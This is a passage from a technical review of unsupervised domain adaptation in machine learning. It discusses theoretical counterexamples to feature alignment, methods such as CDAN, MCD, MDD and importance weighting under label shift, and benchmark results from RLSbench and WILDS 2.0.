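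Additional labels also helped less as their number grew. Going from 50 to 100 labels closed another 14% of the gap, but going from 100 to 200 closed only 5%. Each label here is the average of ratings from a group of listeners, so it takes more work to collect than an image label from one person.

Other recent work finds that the first labels are worth the most:

- **Optical networks.** *Cross-Domain Generalization in Optical Networks via Joint Contrastive and Classification Learning* (2026) trains a model on one network to predict the transmission quality of light paths, then fine-tunes it on another. Labelling 1–2% of the target data was often enough to close most of the gap. Beyond about 5%, the task becomes much like ordinary supervised training.
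- **Radar.** *Active Domain Adaptation for mmWave-based HAR via Renyi Entropy-based Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) recognises human activities from radar signals and chooses which target examples to label. It reached 86.81% accuracy with 1% of the target labelled, and the gains slowed beyond 5%.
- **Office images.** In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), a method that chooses its own examples to label adapted a classifier from Webcam to Amazon images. With 40% of the target labelled, it matched a model trained on all of the target data. It beat random selection throughout, although results became erratic when it chose only 25 images per round.

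These percentages are hard to compare because the datasets differ in size. In the Amazon dataset, 2% is about 56 photographs, or fewer than two per class, while 2% of a large dataset could be thousands.

Labels also improve models that have already adapted without them. In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) studied object detectors that adapt by self-training, in which one copy of the network labels the target images and another learns from those labels. They labelled a random 1–10% of the target images by hand and added an ordinary supervised loss on those images. This raised average precision by 1.7 to 18.3 points across four methods, two detectors and several tasks. One method's average precision rose from 53.7 to 58.7 with 5% of the images labelled.

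They then tried ten more elaborate uses of the same labels, such as correcting the network's confidence thresholds or recovering objects it had missed, but none consistently beat the supervised loss. Their main plot compares the results with a source-only detector and one trained on fully labelled target data, so it doesn't show how well a detector would do with the same 5% of labels and no adaptation.

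Whether to label or adapt therefore depends largely on how hard labels are to get. If someone can label a photograph in ten seconds, 100 labels take about 17 minutes, probably less than setting up and tuning an adversarial method. Getting a labelled example of a bearing fault may require a machine to break, in which case even a modest gain from unlabelled data could be worth having.

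## Why can well-aligned features still misclassify the target?

Training can reduce both the source error and the divergence between source and target features to zero, yet produce a classifier that gets every target example wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proved this with an example on the number line.

### A perfect match with every label wrong

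Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above it. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 labels every source and target input correctly, so λ, the joint error of the best single classifier, is 0.

Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to inputs up to 0 and subtracts 1 from positive inputs. The features of both domains then lie evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can beat chance. But the labels run in opposite directions:

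| Domain | Input | Feature | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

At each feature value, any classifier is wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 100%. Training on source labels brings the source error to 0% and therefore the target error to 100%. Without adaptation, a threshold at −0.5 would have labelled every target input as 1 and been right half the time.

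The Ben-David bound still holds. For classifiers that output 1 on an interval, its three terms (source error, half the divergence, and λ) are 0, 1 and 0 before the mapping and 0, 0 and 1 after it. The total is still 1, but alignment has moved it from the divergence term, which the developer can estimate without target labels, to λ, which can't be estimated without them.

Another feature, the input's distance from 0.5, aligns the domains without harming target accuracy. It is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5 in both domains, and in both a distance below 1 means label 1. Source error and divergence are again zero, and target error is now zero too. More unlabelled data would not help the developer choose between the two features.

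Zhao and colleagues' lower bound concerns failures that arise when class proportions differ between domains. Here, half of the examples in each domain have label 1, so this failure has a different cause.

The example is artificial, but Zhao and colleagues also saw target accuracy fall in real training when they ran DANN on four pairs drawn from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Target accuracy peaked within about ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in class proportions, though the experiment doesn't rule out that mismatched classes contributed.

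### When source data cannot show which features matter

Suppose that in the source photographs every 7 has a dark background and every 1 a light one, and that in the target the backgrounds are swapped. A network could learn to use either the stroke or the background, since both fit the source labels equally well.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a formal example. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and its label is 1 when the second is positive. The source fills the two quadrants where the coordinates have opposite signs, and the target fills the other two. The feature extractor can keep only one coordinate, and either one covers the same range in both domains. A classifier trained on the source using the second coordinate learns to output 1 when it is positive, which is also correct on the target.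 A classifier using the first coordinate learns to output 1 when it is negative, which is correct on the source but wrong on every target input.

| Quadrant | Domain | Correct label | Using first coordinate | Using second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower left | Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |

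(The printed example names the second coordinate as both the one that works and the one that fails, and gives the same rule for both. The table corrects this.)

Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, so either choice gives perfect alignment. Either also classifies every source example correctly, but the first gets every target label wrong. An aligned feature that classifies both domains perfectly does exist, but nothing in the data identifies it. Johansson and colleagues point out that no adaptation method, whether or not it aligns features, can solve this problem unless the developer adds an assumption.

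Alignment can also discard information. If the target filled all four quadrants evenly, the first coordinate would still be aligned, but it would contain no information about the target labels, so any classifier using it alone would be wrong half the time.

Overlap between the domains removes the ambiguity. If 5% of source examples came from the two target quadrants, the rule on the first coordinate would get those 5% wrong, and training would favour the second coordinate. This only requires the source to cover the target, not to match its distribution. In one pair of examples, Johansson and colleagues found a smaller MMD when the source missed part of the target than when it covered all of it. Their measure of missing coverage was 0.33 in the first case and 0 in the second.

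They use this measure in a new bound on the target error, which is the sum of the reweighted source error, a penalty for missing coverage, and an information-loss term that the developer cannot observe. An invertible feature extractor makes the information-loss term zero but can't improve coverage. They conjecture that near-invertible extractors keep the term small, which would justify reconstruction losses like DSN's.

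DSN's reconstruction loss would not prevent the failure on the number line. The shared feature could be x + 0.5 for source inputs and x − 1.5 for target inputs, so that both lie evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The private feature could be −0.5 for every source input and 1.5 for every target input. Adding the two features reconstructs every input exactly, and the difference loss is zero apart from sampling noise because the shared features average zero. The classifier still reverses the target labels.

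In practice, information loss may be the smaller problem. Johansson and colleagues trained DANN on digits with some classes removed from the target, which raised its target error. They then froze the features and fitted a new classifier to target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features still contained most of the information needed to classify the target, but the classifier trained on source labels was using them wrongly.

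### Features that transfer without alignment

Low divergence isn't necessary for good transfer either. In the four-quadrant example, a feature extractor that keeps both coordinates lets a flexible domain classifier separate the domains perfectly, yet a label predictor that uses only the second coordinate still classifies every point correctly.

In Ganin and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, denoising autoencoder features made the domains easier to tell apart, yet they raised the plain network's accuracy on all twelve source-target pairs, from an average of 76.1% to 80.3%. There were six times as many autoencoder features as raw word counts, which may be partly why the domains were easier to separate.

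### Conditioning the domain classifier on predicted classes

In the number-line example, alignment matches source examples of one class with target examples of the other. Aligning the domains class by class would prevent this, but it requires target labels. Methods usually substitute pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own predictions on the target.

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses pseudo-labels in a method called CDAN. CDAN's domain classifier receives every feature multiplied by every class probability. For example, features (2, 3) and class probabilities (0.9, 0.1) give (1.8, 2.7, 0.2, 0.3). The features therefore appear mainly in the positions for the predicted class, here the first two.

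Multiplying the features by the class predictions can reveal differences that a weak domain classifier would miss. Suppose two equally common classes have features −1 and 1 in the source, and −3 and 3 in the target. The average feature is 0 in both domains, so a domain classifier that compares only averages finds no difference. If the class predictions are right, the products average (−0.5, 0.5) in the source and (−1.5, 1.5) in the target, so the same classifier can detect the difference. A more flexible domain classifier could have detected it from the features alone.

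Once the features match completely, conditioning on predictions adds nothing. The predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, the pairs of features and predictions do too. On the number line, a feature of 0.8 gets the prediction 1 in both domains. CDAN's domain classifier can do no better than chance, and every target prediction is still wrong. Long and colleagues' error bound for CDAN still includes the best classifier's joint error on the two domains.

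CDAN therefore needs most target predictions to be right while the features are still changing. A wrong prediction pulls a target example towards source examples of the wrong class, which makes the mistake harder to reverse. To reduce this effect, Long and colleagues give each example the weight 1 + exp(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted class probabilities. The weight is 2 when the prediction is certain and, if there are many classes, just over 1 when all of them are predicted to be equally likely. Even the least certain examples therefore keep at least half the maximum weight, and examples that are misclassified with certainty get the full weight.

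In their analysis, correct predictions had low entropy and wrong ones had high entropy, as the weighting requires. The weighting would not help in the number-line example, where a classifier would be most confident near 0 and 1 and would also be wrong about the target there. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) still uses both CDAN and its entropy weights.

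### Using disagreement between classifiers

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the domain classifier with a second label predictor. Their method, MCD, repeats three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and both label predictors on labelled source data.
2. Hold the feature extractor fixed and train the predictors to disagree on target examples while staying accurate on the source.
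3. Hold the predictors fixed and train the feature extractor to reduce their disagreement on the target.

The idea is that two predictors that agree on the source will differ mainly on target features outside the region the source covers. The third step moves those features into that region. Saito and colleagues also assume the joint error is low.

In the four-quadrant example, MCD would detect the problem if the features kept both coordinates. One predictor could use the first coordinate and the other the second, and they would disagree on every target example. But the feature extractor can end the disagreement by moving examples from the upper right quadrant either to the upper left, where both predictors output the correct label, or to the lower right, where both output the wrong one. Disagreement shows that the target labels are uncertain, but not which labels are right. In the number-line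 example, the bad mapping puts every target feature inside the source region, where two predictors that are right on the source agree, so MCD has no disagreement to reduce.

*Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a main label predictor and one adversary. The adversary learns to agree with the main predictor on the source and disagree with it on the target, while the feature extractor learns to prevent this. The paper's measure, the margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), is easier to optimise because it involves a search over one classifier at a time instead of over pairs.

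The MDD bound also contains a joint error. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rich enough class of classifiers makes this error small. That may be true for the raw inputs, but after the bad mapping on the number line, even an unrestricted classifier has a joint error of 1. They also show that, with an unrestricted adversary, the discrepancy is lowest when the feature distributions match, and the bad mapping already makes them match.

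*Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (2026) modifies MDD to adapt CT models to cone-beam CT. Its theorem, which assumes a sufficiently expressive adversary, also guarantees only that source and target features have the same distribution, not that the model will segment the target correctly.

These methods nevertheless do well on standard benchmarks. The table gives average accuracies from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, all using a ResNet-50. Office-Home is a dataset of 65 kinds of object, shown in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs.

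| Method | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.1% | 46.1% | not given |
| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% | not given |
| MCD | 86.5% | not given | 69.2% |
| CDAN with entropy weights | 87.7% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| MDD | 88.9% | 68.1% | 74.6% |

The gains over DANN are probably smaller than reported. The DANN figures are identical to those in the earlier CDAN paper, and when Chaddad and colleagues later reran DANN, it reached 85.0% on Office. That would cut CDAN's lead there from 5.5 points to 2.7.

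MCD's own comparisons have a similar problem. MCD scored 96.2% from SVHN to MNIST, against 71.1% for DANN, but Saito and colleagues took DANN's figure from earlier work and added batch normalisation to their own network. MCD still gains 29 points over the fairer baseline, their source-only model with the same network, which scored 67.1%.

On VisDA-2017 with a larger network, Saito and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.4% for the source-only model, 57.4% for DANN and 71.9% for MCD. DANN did worse than the source-only model on five of the twelve classes, and its accuracy on plants fell from 81.0% to 51.9%. Aligning target examples with the wrong source classes could cause such losses, and so could differences in class proportions between source and target. Acuna and colleagues later got 71.7% from DANN on the same dataset with a different setup, so training details also matter a great deal.

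### Assuming that class boundaries avoid dense regions

Another remedy assumes that examples of a class form clusters, with few examples between them. If so, a decision boundary that cuts through a dense group of target features is probably in the wrong place. Training can move the boundary by rewarding confident predictions on unlabelled target data, and CDAN's entropy weights are partly meant to do this.

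This assumption doesn't help on the original number line, because the features have no gap. Removing every input within 0.1 of the class boundaries at −0.5 and 1.5 creates one. After the bad mapping, both domains have one cluster between 0 and 0.4 and another between 0.6 and 1. A boundary at 0.5 avoids both clusters and gives confident predictions, but every target label is wrong, because the assumption determines only which examples belong together, not which label each group should have.

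The classifier's initial predictions determine which label a cluster gets. Suppose a cluster contains 100 target images of a 3, and the classifier initially labels 70 of them 3 and 30 of them 8. Moving the boundary out of the cluster could correct the 30 errors. If the classifier initially labels only 40 of them 3 and the other 60 8, the same step would probably label all 100 as 8. Pseudo-labels can therefore correct errors when they are a minority of the cluster, but tend to entrench them when they are the majority. Moving the boundary out of a cluster also causes errors if the cluster contains two classes, because both get the same label.

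### What theory has added since 2025

Recent guarantees still rely on conditions that cannot be verified from unlabelled target data. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) studies models that count objects in images and aligns foreground and background features separately. The paper acknowledges that even ideal alignment of this kind does not by itself guarantee a lower target error. Alignment should help if it brings the domains closer within each group without raising that group's joint error. Estimating this joint error requires target labels, and the method has to rely on predictions to divide the target images into foreground and background.

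*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that alignment need not conflict with accuracy if it is done within subspaces where class proportions do not differ. But it studies domain generalisation, where the learner has several labelled training domains and no target data.

More positively, *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for recovering the target's class proportions from aligned features under label shift. The condition is that the features' densities in the different classes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The number-line features meet this condition but violate the label shift assumption, because class 1 lies above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target.

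*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead measures the remaining uncertainty about the target labels, using the average entropy of the predicted labels. In the four-quadrant example, if the rules on the first and second coordinates are equally plausible beforehand, both labels remain equally likely for every target example, however many source labels and unlabelled target examples the learner has. For the digits, knowing that strokes rather than backgrounds determine the label would remove the uncertainty, but the developer would have to supply that knowledge.

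## What happens when class proportions differ between domains?

In the number-line example, both domains had the same class proportions, and perfect alignment still led to a wrong label for every target input. When the proportions differ, perfect alignment always causes errors, however similar each class looks in the two domains.

### Why aligned features force errors

Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and training has made the feature distribution identical in both domains.

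1. The classifier's output depends only on the features, so it labels the same share of examples positive in both domains. Call this share q.
2. The source error is at least the difference between q and 50%. If q is 60%, for instance, at least 10% of source examples are false positives.
3. In the same way, the target error is at least the difference between q and 90%.
4. Whatever q is, these two differences add up to at least 40 points.

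So with perfectly aligned features,

source error + target error ≥ |share of positives in source − share of positives in target|

which is 0.4 here. With more than two classes, the right-hand side is half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions.

Training on source labels pushes the source error towards zero, which leaves a target error of at least 40%. A classifier that always predicted "positive" would be wrong on only 10% of the target. Under pure label shift, a source-only model might have classified every example in both domains correctly, in which case alignment alone causes the errors.

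The errors arise because the target has a higher proportion of positives than the source. When the overall feature distributions match, at least 40 of every 100 target examples must be positives with the features of source negatives. Matching the features class by class would avoid this, but the overall distributions would then differ. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that no feature extractor can achieve both kinds of matching when class proportions differ, provided the classes' feature distributions are linearly independent. With two classes, linear independence only requires the two distributions to differ, which any useful classifier needs.

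Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. In the example, the label distance is 0.38, so perfect alignment gives a bound of 0.07, much weaker than 0.4. If the feature distance is 0.2, the bound falls to 0.02.

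The simple argument also extends to imperfect alignment, because the difference between domains in the share of positive predictions is limited by how much their features differ. For a feature distance of 0.2, it still gives a lower bound of 0.16. Zhao and colleagues' version is useful mainly because it uses the divergence that DANN minimises when its domain classifier is unrestricted, which links the training objective directly to the errors. They also extend it to methods with a separate feature extractor for each domain, so these methods do not avoid the problem.

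### Adaptation methods under changed proportions

Most adaptation benchmarks have similar class proportions in both domains, so they rarely expose this weakness. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tests for it using 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. It resamples the target to change its class proportions and leaves the source unchanged.

Garg and colleagues drew the new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones, with smaller values of a parameter α giving larger shifts. By their formula, if a class originally made up half of the target, its new share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at α = 10, 25 at α = 3, 35 at α = 1 and 41 at α = 0.5. They used two random seeds at each of five levels, including no added shift, which gave 560 pairs. They compared 13 methods, chose the settings and stopping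 points without target labels, and trained more than 30,000 models.

On images, the adaptation methods held up at α = 10 and α = 3. At α = 1 and α = 0.5 they all got worse, often falling below the source-only model. At α = 0.5, only Noisy Student, which repeatedly retrains a network on its own pseudo-labels, did not fall below it. On text, DANN got worse as the shift grew, while CDAN and simple pseudo-labelling were less sensitive to it.

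Averaged over all five levels, DANN beat the source-only model on only six of the 14 datasets. Methods based on pseudo-labels also had failures, which the argument about aligned features can't explain because these methods do not require the features to match. Those failures may have occurred because a classifier trained on the source proportions produces pseudo-labels biased towards those proportions.

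A newer leaderboard, *BatchBench* (2026), poses a similar problem in biology. Models have to identify which chemical compound was applied to cells in microscope images. The test images come from sources absent from the training data and have different class proportions. Submissions may adapt to the unlabelled test images. The leaderboard is partly meant to test whether methods developed on ordinary photographs transfer to this setting.

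### Balancing the classes and reweighting the output

Garg and colleagues also tested a correction that works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each epoch, label the target with the current classifier and resample it so that every predicted class is equally common. Then run one epoch of the adaptation method on the two balanced sets.
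3. After training, estimate the target's true class proportions, multiply each predicted probability by the proportion for its class, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

The first two steps aim to remove the difference in class proportions during alignment, and the third corrects the classifier's probabilities for the target proportions. Suppose the balanced classifier gives an image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, but 20% of the target images are 3s and 80% are 8s. Multiplying each probability by that class's target proportion gives 0.12 and 0.32. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 27% and 73%, so the prediction changes from 3 to 8.

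The third step can't simply count the classifier's predictions, because the classifier's mistakes distort the count. Suppose held-out source data show that the classifier labels 90% of positives and 20% of negatives as positive. If it labels 83% of the target data as positive, the true share of positives p satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.83, which gives p = 90%.

The table gives accuracy averaged over all five levels of shift.

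| Data | Source-only | Source-only, reweighted | DANN | DANN, balanced and reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, renderings to photographs | 53.4% | 52.1% | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| FMoW, satellite images | 69.0% | 70.3% | 60.1% | 54.5% |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 86.8% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Income from census data | 77.4% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
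| Hospital readmission | 57.6% | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.2% |

Garg and colleagues report that the correction often gains 2 to 10 points when proportions change a lot and loses less than half a point when they do not change. The average gains in the table are smaller partly because they include the levels with little or no shift.

The second column is a control. On images, corrected DANN beats the reweighted source-only model by 2.8 points on average. On online comments and income it does slightly worse, and on readmission the two perform almost equally. So for text and tabular data, most of the improvement over the plain source-only model comes from adjusting the output, which requires no alignment.

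Correcting for class proportions can also do harm. On FMoW, reweighting alone raised DANN from 60.1% to 61.6%, but balancing alone lowered it to 56.4%. FMoW's classes are already uneven, so balancing may repeat a few examples of the rare classes many times. It also uses pseudo-labels, which are probably least accurate for those classes.

FixMatch with the correction performed best on images, at 74.1%. FixMatch trains the network to give a heavily distorted target image the same label it confidently gives a lightly distorted copy.

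### Generalised label shift and weighted alignment

Another response is to change what alignment tries to match. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose an assumption weaker than ordinary label shift. Generalised label shift requires only the features within each class, not the inputs themselves, to have the same distribution in both domains:

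P_S(features given class y) = P_T(features given class y), for every class y

If the features record only the outline of a digit, each class could have the same feature distribution in both domains even though the images look very different. Matching distributions within each class allows a classifier to be perfect in both domains when class proportions differ, while matching only the overall distributions does not. If the distributions match within each class, the classifier has the same error rate on that class in both domains. Its target error then can't exceed its error on the worst source class, whatever the target proportions, so a classifier that gets at most 5% of any source class wrong gets at most 5% of the target wrong.

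Under this condition, the target's features match the source's once each source example has the weight

w_y = (share of class y in target) / (share of class y in source)

If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, source positives get a weight of 1.8 and source negatives get 0.2. The weighted source then has 90% positives too, so aligning it with the target no longer pushes positives in among the negatives. Tachet des Combes and colleagues apply these weights to the source part of DANN's domain loss. They separately weight the classification loss so that every source class counts equally.

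### When the weights can be estimated

The weights come from the same kind of calculation as the estimated proportions in RLSbench, which depends on three conditions.

- **Every target class must occur in the source.** Otherwise the weight would require dividing by zero.
- **The classifier must distinguish the classes.** If it labels 60% of positives and 60% of negatives as positive, the count of predictions gives no information about the proportions. If it labels 55% and 45%, an error of 2 points in the count becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated share. (In matrix terms, the confusion matrix must be invertible, and preferably not close to singular.)
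- **Generalised label shift must already hold.** Suppose the classifier from the earlier example recognises only 70% of positives in the target, instead of 90%. With 90% true positives, it would label 65% of the target positive, and the calculation would put the true share at 64%.

The third condition makes the method circular, because estimating good weights requires features that satisfy the condition, and good weights are supposed to produce those features. Wrong weights can therefore persist. If unweighted alignment is perfect and the source error is zero, the classifier labels 50% of the target positive, so the method estimates that half of the target is positive and leaves all the weights at 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the estimate is stable in this situation, but not that it is correct. They start the weights at 1 and update them after every epoch, so that training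 can improve them before the wrong alignment is complete.

Correct weights would not prevent the number-line failure either, because every weight there is 1 and weighted alignment is the same as ordinary alignment.

The weights usually helped in experiments. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 adaptation tasks between two sets of handwritten digits by removing classes from one domain or the other. Weighted DANN beat ordinary DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in class proportions. Weighted CDAN beat ordinary CDAN on 94, with an average gain of 2.3 points across the tasks.

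They also made standard datasets uneven by keeping only 30% of the source examples in half the classes. The last column gives the accuracy with the true weights, which a developer without target labels wouldn't have.

| Uneven source data | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
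| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Weighting added 1.2 to 2.7 points on the original datasets, where the classes are more even. On the uneven digits, nearly all of the benefit came from weighting the domain loss. With true weights, weighting the domain loss alone raised DANN to 94.4%, while weighting the classification loss alone raised it to 84.5%.

These accuracies are optimistic because Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. In RLSbench, where training stopped according to source accuracy, weighted DANN averaged 70.8% on images, compared with 70.9% for ordinary DANN. Under severe shifts, the weighted versions often fell below the source-only model. Garg and colleagues suggest that example weights have little effect on large networks trained for many epochs, while resampling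 still works. That may be true of the classification loss, but it less obviously explains the results for the domain loss, where the weights mattered most.

The most extreme change in class proportions occurs when some source classes are absent from the target, which is called partial domain adaptation. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) draws new labelled training data from a constructed domain with corrected class proportions, instead of only weighting the existing examples. It also aligns features within each class that the domains share. Like other class-by-class alignment methods, it needs inferred target labels.

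### When the link between data source and label changes

A related problem can arise even when the overall class proportions stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a model to find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. One hospital supplied notes from patients already suspected of drug abuse, so 80% of its notes are positive, compared with 20% at the other. The model may learn to treat the first hospital's abbreviations as evidence of drug abuse. If that hospital later sends all its notes, the model will classify too many of them as positive.

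In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call a change in the class proportions within each source of data "provenance shift", where provenance means the source an example came from. Unlike in unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled examples from every source.

The earlier argument limits adversarial training as a remedy here, because the hospitals' training notes have different class proportions. If the features are perfectly aligned, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 0.6. Adversarial training can make the hospital hard to identify from the features, but a domain classifier could guess the hospital correctly 80% of the time from the correct label alone, so hiding the hospital completely means hiding information about the label.

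The features should instead hide which hospital a note came from among notes with the same label. A conditional version of DANN is designed to do this by also giving the domain classifier each note's true label, which is possible here because all the training data are labelled.

Tan and colleagues tested these methods by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on six text datasets. Three combine data from different sources, such as notes from two medical institutions. The other three treat an attribute, such as the patient's sex or the text's genre, as the source. In training, about 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and the main test reversed these shares. Overall, half of the examples were positive in both training and testing.

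The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst. Upsampling repeats examples and downsampling discards them until every source has the same share of positives.

| Method | Datasets with different sources | Datasets split by attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | 38% |
| DANN | 57% | 34% |
| Conditional DANN | 56% | 38% |
| CORAL | 58% | 39% |
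| Upsampling | 64% | 56% |
| Downsampling | 65% | 62% |

Neither adversarial method beat ordinary training on average, and both did much worse than simple resampling. Downsampling did best, even though balancing the groups at these proportions means discarding about 60% of the training data.

The evidence that adversarial training hurts performance is weaker. DANN's average drop of four points on the attribute datasets is close to the variation between runs. It dropped five points in classifying the relation between two sentences, but the adversarial loss had a weight below 0.05, chosen by the search over settings, so much of the drop may come from other settings or chance. On the notes from two medical institutions, DANN scored 85%, against 83% for ordinary training, while conditional DANN and downsampling both scored 87%.

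Tan and colleagues also state more generally that adversarial training can reduce robustness, but they base this claim on earlier work. One study they cite, by Kumar and colleagues in 2022, applies directly to DANN. It argues that when label and domain are correlated, a domain classifier may rely on features related to the label, so removing those features damages the main task. Another, by Moayeri and colleagues in 2022, concerns training on deliberately perturbed inputs, a different technique that is also called adversarial training.

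A developer can measure a model's sensitivity to provenance shift before deployment by resampling labelled test data to vary the link between source and label. Under ordinary training on the three datasets with different sources, worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' shares of positives. A straight line explained 86% to 97% of the variation. Accuracy on data like the training set poorly predicted accuracy after the shift.

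## How well do the methods do on shifts met in practice?

Most of the large gains from alignment were measured in tests on digits, drawings and pictures of office objects. The domains in these tests differ mainly in style, such as photographs and sketches of the same things, so the results are weak evidence of how a method will do in a new hospital or with a new sensor. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* cites earlier findings that a method that works on one kind of shift may fail on another.

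Both domains also contain the same classes, usually in similar proportions, whereas a camera trap in a new forest may photograph only a few of the species in the training data. The usual score is average accuracy, which can hide poor results for one region or group of people. Researchers have developed adaptation methods on the same few datasets for years, so the methods still in use may suit those datasets unusually well.

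### Eight realistic shifts in WILDS 2.0

The same paper introduced WILDS 2.0 in 2021 to test methods under more realistic conditions. The benchmark adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight existing datasets:

- **iWildCam:** name the animal in a photograph from a new camera trap.
- **Camelyon17:** detect tumour tissue in slides from a new hospital.
- **FMoW:** identify land use in satellite images from later years than the training images.
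- **PovertyMap:** estimate the wealth of an area in a new country from a satellite image.
- **GlobalWheat:** find the heads of wheat in photographs of new fields.
- **OGB-MolPCBA:** predict the biological activity of molecules with new core structures.
- **CivilComments:** detect toxic comments, including comments that mention particular demographic groups.
- **Amazon:** predict the star rating of a review by a new reviewer.

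The benchmark's developers chose each method's settings on labelled validation data from other domains, such as a hospital that appears in neither the training set nor the test set. This avoids using target labels, which Bousmalis and colleagues used to tune DSN. Tuning is still harder in many real deployments, where a developer may have no such extra domain.

The table gives scores on the target data, with the standard deviation over 3 to 10 runs. The last column gives the scores of a model that also learned from the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples, where those labels were available.

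| Dataset and score | Source-only | CORAL | DANN | Fully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, F1 averaged over species | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 27.9 ± 0.4 | 31.9 ± 1.4 | 44.0 ± 2.3 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 77.9 ± 6.6 | 68.4 ± 9.2 | not available |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 34.1 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 1.7 | 58.7 ± 1.4 |
| PovertyMap, correlation with true wealth | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | not available |
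| GlobalWheat, accuracy | 50.5 ± 1.7 | not run | not run | not available |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | 28.3 ± 0.1 | 26.6 ± 0.2 | 20.4 ± 0.8 | not available |
| CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group | 66.6 ± 1.6 | not run | not run | 69.4 ± 0.6 |
| Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 56.4 ± 0.8 |

(The PovertyMap score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. DANN and CORAL do not carry over easily to locating objects, and CivilComments has no shift between its labelled and unlabelled data for them to remove.)

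DANN and CORAL scored below the source-only model in all twelve comparisons. Several differences are small, including those for both methods on FMoW and for DANN on iWildCam. On OGB-MolPCBA and PovertyMap, the drops clearly exceed the variation between runs. On PovertyMap, alignment also lowered the correlation on data like the training set, from 0.66 to 0.54 with CORAL and 0.50 with DANN. The alignment penalty therefore seems to have damaged the features generally, as well as failing to help them transfer.

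On Camelyon17, the simpler remedy of randomly altering the training images raised the source-only model from 70.8% to 82.0%. The alterations included colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Every method in the table trained on altered images, but DANN still scored below the 70.8% that the source-only model reached without them.

The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and they came from Noisy Student and SwAV. Noisy Student relies on pseudo-labels. SwAV first trains the network to group altered copies of the same unlabelled image together, then fine-tunes it on the source labels. Neither method matches features. On Camelyon17, SwAV reached 91.4% and Noisy Student 86.7%, and both varied much less between runs than the source-only model. On FMoW, SwAV reached 36.3% and Noisy Student 37.8%.

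On FMoW, Noisy Student closed only 13% of the gap to a model trained with full labels. That model had the same architecture, so the network was capable of better results.

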